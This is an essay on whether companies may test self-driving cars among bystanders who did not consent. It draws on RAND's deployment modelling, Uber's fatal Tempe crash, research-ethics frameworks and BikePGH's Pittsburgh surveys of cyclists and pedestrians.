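About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If self-driving cars drove 1 percent of all miles and were 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would save about 37 lives a year. If they drove 80 percent of miles and were 90 percent safer, they would save about 26,600. The total therefore depends much less on how safe the first cars are than on how soon very safe cars become common.

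RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10 percent safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80 percent of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

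The difference is 520,000 lives, or 26,000 for each year of delay. The cars in the late scenario become nearly perfect just five years after those in the early one. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from people starting to buy the cars 20 years sooner, rather than from the cars improving faster.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios to compare releasing self-driving cars when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, the main report on the results, found no scenario in which waiting saved more lives in the long term. In the short term, the earlier release was better in "nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

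Waiting to deploy self-driving cars would lead to few or no additional deaths if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, which RAND considered implausible. But Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, less than 0.01 percent of the distance Americans drive in a year. This record is not yet enough to show a reduction in deaths, but it suggests that a small fleet can make much of the progress that RAND expected to require mass deployment.

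The policy of releasing cars when they are 10 percent safer would also be hard to apply. Kalra, who had earlier calculated that it could take billions of miles to show even a 20 percent improvement, acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of the self-driving company Nuro at the time, though RAND says this did not influence the work.)

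Others doubted that self-driving cars would save many lives. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes the group's founder, Harvey Rosenfield, calling claims of a dramatic reduction in deaths "simply speculation". That was fair in 2017, but Waymo's injury record has since made such claims much less speculative.

The model doesn't cover prototypes, but it suggests that delaying a successful technology would result in many deaths. A loss of 26,000 lives a year would far exceed the known deaths caused by test cars.

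That comparison matters only if protecting bystanders delays the technology. A second person in each car costs money but need not delay development by a year. Careless testing can cause longer delays. Uber stopped its road tests for nine months after Herzberg's death, and Cruise never recovered from its crash in San Francisco.

### Learner drivers and pizza deliveries

On Brad Ideas, Brad Templeton defends the fourth premise by comparing a test car to a teenager learning to drive. Teenagers start in a car park but soon have to practise in traffic, with an adult beside them who may have a second brake pedal. Nobody asks the other people on the road for permission. The practice makes only that teenager a better driver, whereas a lesson from one test car can improve the whole fleet.

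Templeton also suggests a limit on the risk. If a test car and its safety driver together are at least as safe as an ordinary driver, the test endangers the public no more than a pizza delivery does. People accept that risk for a pizza, so they should be willing to accept it for a technology that might save many lives.

This is a sensible standard, but a test programme can easily fail to meet it. Uber's cars reportedly needed help from the safety driver every 13 miles. Suppose 1 in 100 of those interventions prevented a crash. The car alone would then have crashed every 1,300 miles. To match the human rate of one police-reported crash per 300,000 miles, the safety drivers could have missed no more than about 1 in 230 of the dangerous failures. The miss rate in Victor and colleagues' track experiments was 28 percent.

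Templeton acknowledges that the comparison with learners is imperfect. Developers have billions of dollars, so they can afford safer ways to develop the cars if any exist. Humans learn fast and start out much better than robots at some kinds of perception and judgment. Supervising a test car is also harder than teaching a beginner, because it goes on for much longer and the supervisor becomes complacent as the car improves.

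Governments and insurers also know from long experience roughly how dangerous learner drivers are, but nobody knows how often a new prototype will fail. A software fault can affect every car in a fleet, rather than just one car as a learner's bad habit does. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it.

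Most adults once learned to drive or rely on people who did, so the risks and benefits of learning to drive are roughly mutual. A pedestrian near a test car bears a risk for a company's benefit without imposing a similar one in return. The comparison with learner drivers shows that society can reasonably allow some risk without individual consent, but it does not show that a company may impose the same risk for profit.

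### Research on people who were not asked

Goedicke and colleagues compare road tests to research on human subjects. The main US regulation on such research, the Common Rule, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to add to general knowledge. They argue that road tests fit this definition. The rule covers federally funded research, so it doesn't directly apply to most road tests. It is also unclear whether passers-by would count as "human subjects", though the tests put them at risk either way.

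The rule is based on three principles from the Belmont Report, an influential statement of research ethics. Respect for persons usually requires informed consent. Beneficence requires that researchers keep risks as low as possible and that the expected benefits outweigh those risks. Justice requires a fair division of burdens and benefits.

Even if consent was unnecessary, Uber's test in Tempe failed the second of these requirements, because Uber left out safeguards that would have reduced the risk without stopping it from learning how its software drove.

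Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents a related objection to the claim that people would die in traffic anyway. A drug company can't avoid the rules on clinical trials by arguing that people will die of cancer during the trial. The post describes both this objection and the statistical argument for self-driving cars as compelling.

The comparison with drug trials is also imperfect. Everyone who takes a new drug in a trial is exposed to its side effects, while most people who encounter a test car notice nothing unusual. But unlike patients in a trial, bystanders cannot refuse to take part and have no prospect of benefiting directly.

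Requiring every bystander's consent would stop nearly all road tests. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) gives three reasons why individual consent doesn't work for many new technologies. It may be impossible to identify everyone affected. Each of them would have a veto, however large the benefit to society. The information needed for an informed decision may not exist yet, because the experiment is partly meant to discover the risks.

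Medical researchers may test emergency treatments on unconscious patients without their consent if a review board approves the study, representatives of the community are consulted, and the results are made public. Goedicke and colleagues think approval by public authorities could play a similar role for road tests. The main difference is that pedestrians don't need a self-driving car, whereas emergency patients already need treatment and may benefit from the new one.

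### When a lower average hides a higher risk

Companies and future passengers stand to gain most from road tests, while the risk falls on people who happen to be nearby now. Koopman and Widen call this a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. They add that a benefit years away should count for less if it may never arrive.

Risk can also move from one group to another even if fewer people die overall. If self-driving cars raised pedestrian and cyclist deaths in the US by half and cut all other road deaths by 30 percent from 2024 levels, total road deaths would fall by 13 percent, but about 4,100 more pedestrians and cyclists would die each year.

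Koopman and Widen treat a reduction in total deaths as necessary but not sufficient. They cite an example from Noah Goodall in which self-driving cars kill 1,000 fewer vehicle occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives on balance, yet people might reasonably reject it. A European Commission report goes further and recommends that no category of road user should face a higher risk.

Applied strictly, that rule would mean rejecting the car in Goodall's example and leaving 1,000 occupants to die. Someone who divides road users into enough small groups will also nearly always find one that seems worse off, if only by chance. A more workable rule would require the company to look for such groups and fix the cause, rather than ban any car that makes one group less safe.

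The objection is stronger against testing than against a finished car. During a test, nobody knows whether the 1,000 lives will be saved, and the company can often protect pedestrians by spending more on supervision. So far, Waymo's cars seem to have made streets safer for pedestrians too, though road workers in closed freeway lanes may be an exception.

Koopman and Widen also argue that the law doesn't offset one death against other lives saved. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients is still responsible for killing one through negligence. A company would likewise be responsible for a death it could have prevented with ordinary precautions.

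In *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Stilgoe argued more broadly against counting only deaths. Elon Musk had told a journalist to "do the bloody math" on how many lives Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, could save. Stilgoe replied that even though flying is safer than driving, people expect investigators to find the cause of a plane crash and prevent another. New technology may also benefit mainly people who are already well off, and cities may redesign their streets to suit it, for instance by keeping pedestrians away from the road.

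These are good reasons to consider more than the number of deaths, but not to ignore it. Stilgoe's point about planes is a reason to investigate crashes and explain them publicly, but it doesn't mean that a technology with fewer crashes is no better.

Koopman and Widen ask whether companies should test prototypes in historically disadvantaged areas, where people who are hurt are likely to receive less compensation. Lower compensation would give companies a reason to test in poorer neighbourhoods to keep their legal costs down.

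### Conditions for a responsible experiment

Van de Poel proposes replacing individual consent with a broader set of 16 conditions based on four principles. He developed them by comparing three codes of research ethics (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule) and adapting their requirements to new technology. The table summarises the conditions and compares them with what Uber and Arizona did before the Tempe crash.

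| Principle | Conditions | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn first; monitor the experiment; be willing to change or stop it; contain risks; scale up carefully; keep the set-up flexible and avoid becoming locked into the technology; don't undermine society's ability to cope with surprises | Uber tested on a closed track first, but it rarely checked its videos and drove at 45 mph at night with Volvo's emergency braking off |
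| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; divide responsibilities clearly | Safer cars were a reasonable hope, but Uber had no dedicated safety manager |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform people; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw | The governor welcomed Uber, but the state required no application, and Herzberg did not know about the experiment |
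| Justice | Protect vulnerable people, exclude them or make sure they benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | Pedestrians had no special protection, and Uber settled with the family after the death |

Checking these conditions is more useful than asking only whether people consented, because a company can meet most of them without speaking to every pedestrian. It also separates the failures Uber could have corrected itself from those that were Arizona's responsibility.

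The right to withdraw is the hardest condition to apply. Someone who wanted to avoid all test cars in a city might have to stay indoors. If they could make the company leave their street, they would have the individual veto that van de Poel considers too strict. But without this right, a majority might sacrifice a minority for the common good, which is why he includes it. A neighbourhood or city could withdraw as a group, which would protect its residents without letting one person stop every test.

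### What people in Pittsburgh thought

Uber began testing self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016. BikePGH, a local cycling and walking group, soon received complaints from people who felt they had been included in a dangerous experiment. The group ran two surveys of people who shared the streets with the cars.

BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) covers 321 responses from the group's 2,900 donor-members and 798 from the public. About 10 percent of the members who responded disapproved of using Pittsburgh as a test site, whether or not they had cycled near a test car. Among the public respondents, 20 percent of those who had not cycled near one disapproved, compared with 16 percent of those who had.

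The evidence is weak for BikePGH's conclusion that experience made people more accepting. If the public respondents were split evenly, there were about 400 in each group, and a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. People who already liked the cars may also have been more willing to cycle near them.

BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) covers 795 people. Of these, 53 percent had cycled near a test car and 61 percent had encountered one on foot. About 70 percent approved of Pittsburgh as a test site and 19 percent disapproved. Respondents felt safer around the test cars than around human drivers, and 72 percent expected self-driving cars to make the streets safer.

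Herzberg's death had made 37 percent of respondents more negative about sharing the road with self-driving cars, while about 60 percent said it had not changed their opinion. In written comments, many directed their distrust at Uber rather than the technology. Respondents split evenly among "yes", "no" and "not sure" on whether to limit the cars to 25 mph and whether to require two safety drivers. They overwhelmingly wanted companies to report safety incidents to the authorities, even those that didn't require a police report.

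Neither survey shows what Pittsburgh residents in general thought. People chose whether to respond, and nearly half of those in the 2019 survey said they were BikePGH members. Fewer than 5 percent of its respondents were under 24, and 94 percent had a car in the household. Both surveys also predate Waymo's first driverless service for the general public, so they can't show how people feel about cars with nobody at the wheel.

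People can also approve of Pittsburgh as a test site without agreeing to face the risk themselves. Some respondents may have approved because they expected new jobs, and the 70 percent who approved can't consent for the 19 percent who objected. The survey is better evidence that many people would accept tests under certain conditions, especially if companies were open about what went wrong.

People may demand a far larger safety improvement from finished cars than the 10 percent in RAND's early scenario. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu, Yang and Xu which found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement. These answers are hard to interpret because few people have a clear sense of how much risk they already accept in ordinary traffic.

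### Substitutes for individual consent

Public approval is the closest substitute for individual consent, but officials need to know what they are approving. Arizona's elected governor supported the Tempe tests, which gave them some democratic backing, but the state never asked Uber how it supervised its safety drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *Arizona’s revolt against self-driving cars should be a wake-up call* (2019) says that Uber had moved its tests to Arizona partly to avoid California's stricter rules. A company that can choose the most permissive state can expose that state's residents to tests that people elsewhere would have restricted.

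Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) found that developers generally kept their own safety measures secret. They recommended regular demonstrations in which companies would show regulators, safety advocates and potential customers how their cars drove. Bystanders should see these demonstrations too. The companies shouldn't choose the situations, because a staged demonstration can hide a car's weaknesses. In a lecture reported by the Austrian university BOKU (2019), Stilgoe described promotional videos of Tesla's Autopilot as performances that were "doomed to succeed". An outside examiner could set the tests instead, as the Michigan team did.

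Communities could also help decide how the cars should behave. Reed Mobility (2023) describes a proposal to turn society's expectations of good driving into mathematical goals for the software, with input from the people affected. They would then have some influence over choices such as how much space a car leaves a cyclist, but they would still need a separate say in whether the tests went ahead.

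A company can notify the public at little expense by marking its cars clearly and publishing its routes. This gives people a chance to be careful and to complain. Some cyclists in Pittsburgh said they rode extra carefully around test cars, while others deliberately tested the cars' reactions. But notice isn't consent, and putting up a sign shouldn't let a company blame a pedestrian for failing to avoid a car.

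Compensation for injuries is necessary but can't justify a test by itself. No payment can undo a death, and if compensation were enough, any company with enough money could buy the right to endanger people. Companies could also compensate a community for the risk before anyone is hurt. Some of BikePGH's respondents wanted companies to help pay for public transport, pavements and cycle lanes. Better cycle lanes would also protect people from ordinary drivers, so they would be worth having even if the technology failed. Goedicke and colleagues see their proposal for shared safety data as another form of compensation.

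The power to stop a test protects people only if someone uses it in time. In the 2017 survey, a cyclist reported being hit by the mirror of an Uber test car, which Uber denied. Another respondent, who had ridden in a test car, said the safety driver braked to avoid a pedestrian and then lied about having intervened. Neither account proves what happened, but no public office in Pittsburgh was collecting such reports at the time. BikePGH created its own form for them. A city or state could run a similar system, require the company to keep its recordings of any reported incident, and suspend the test if they showed a serious danger.
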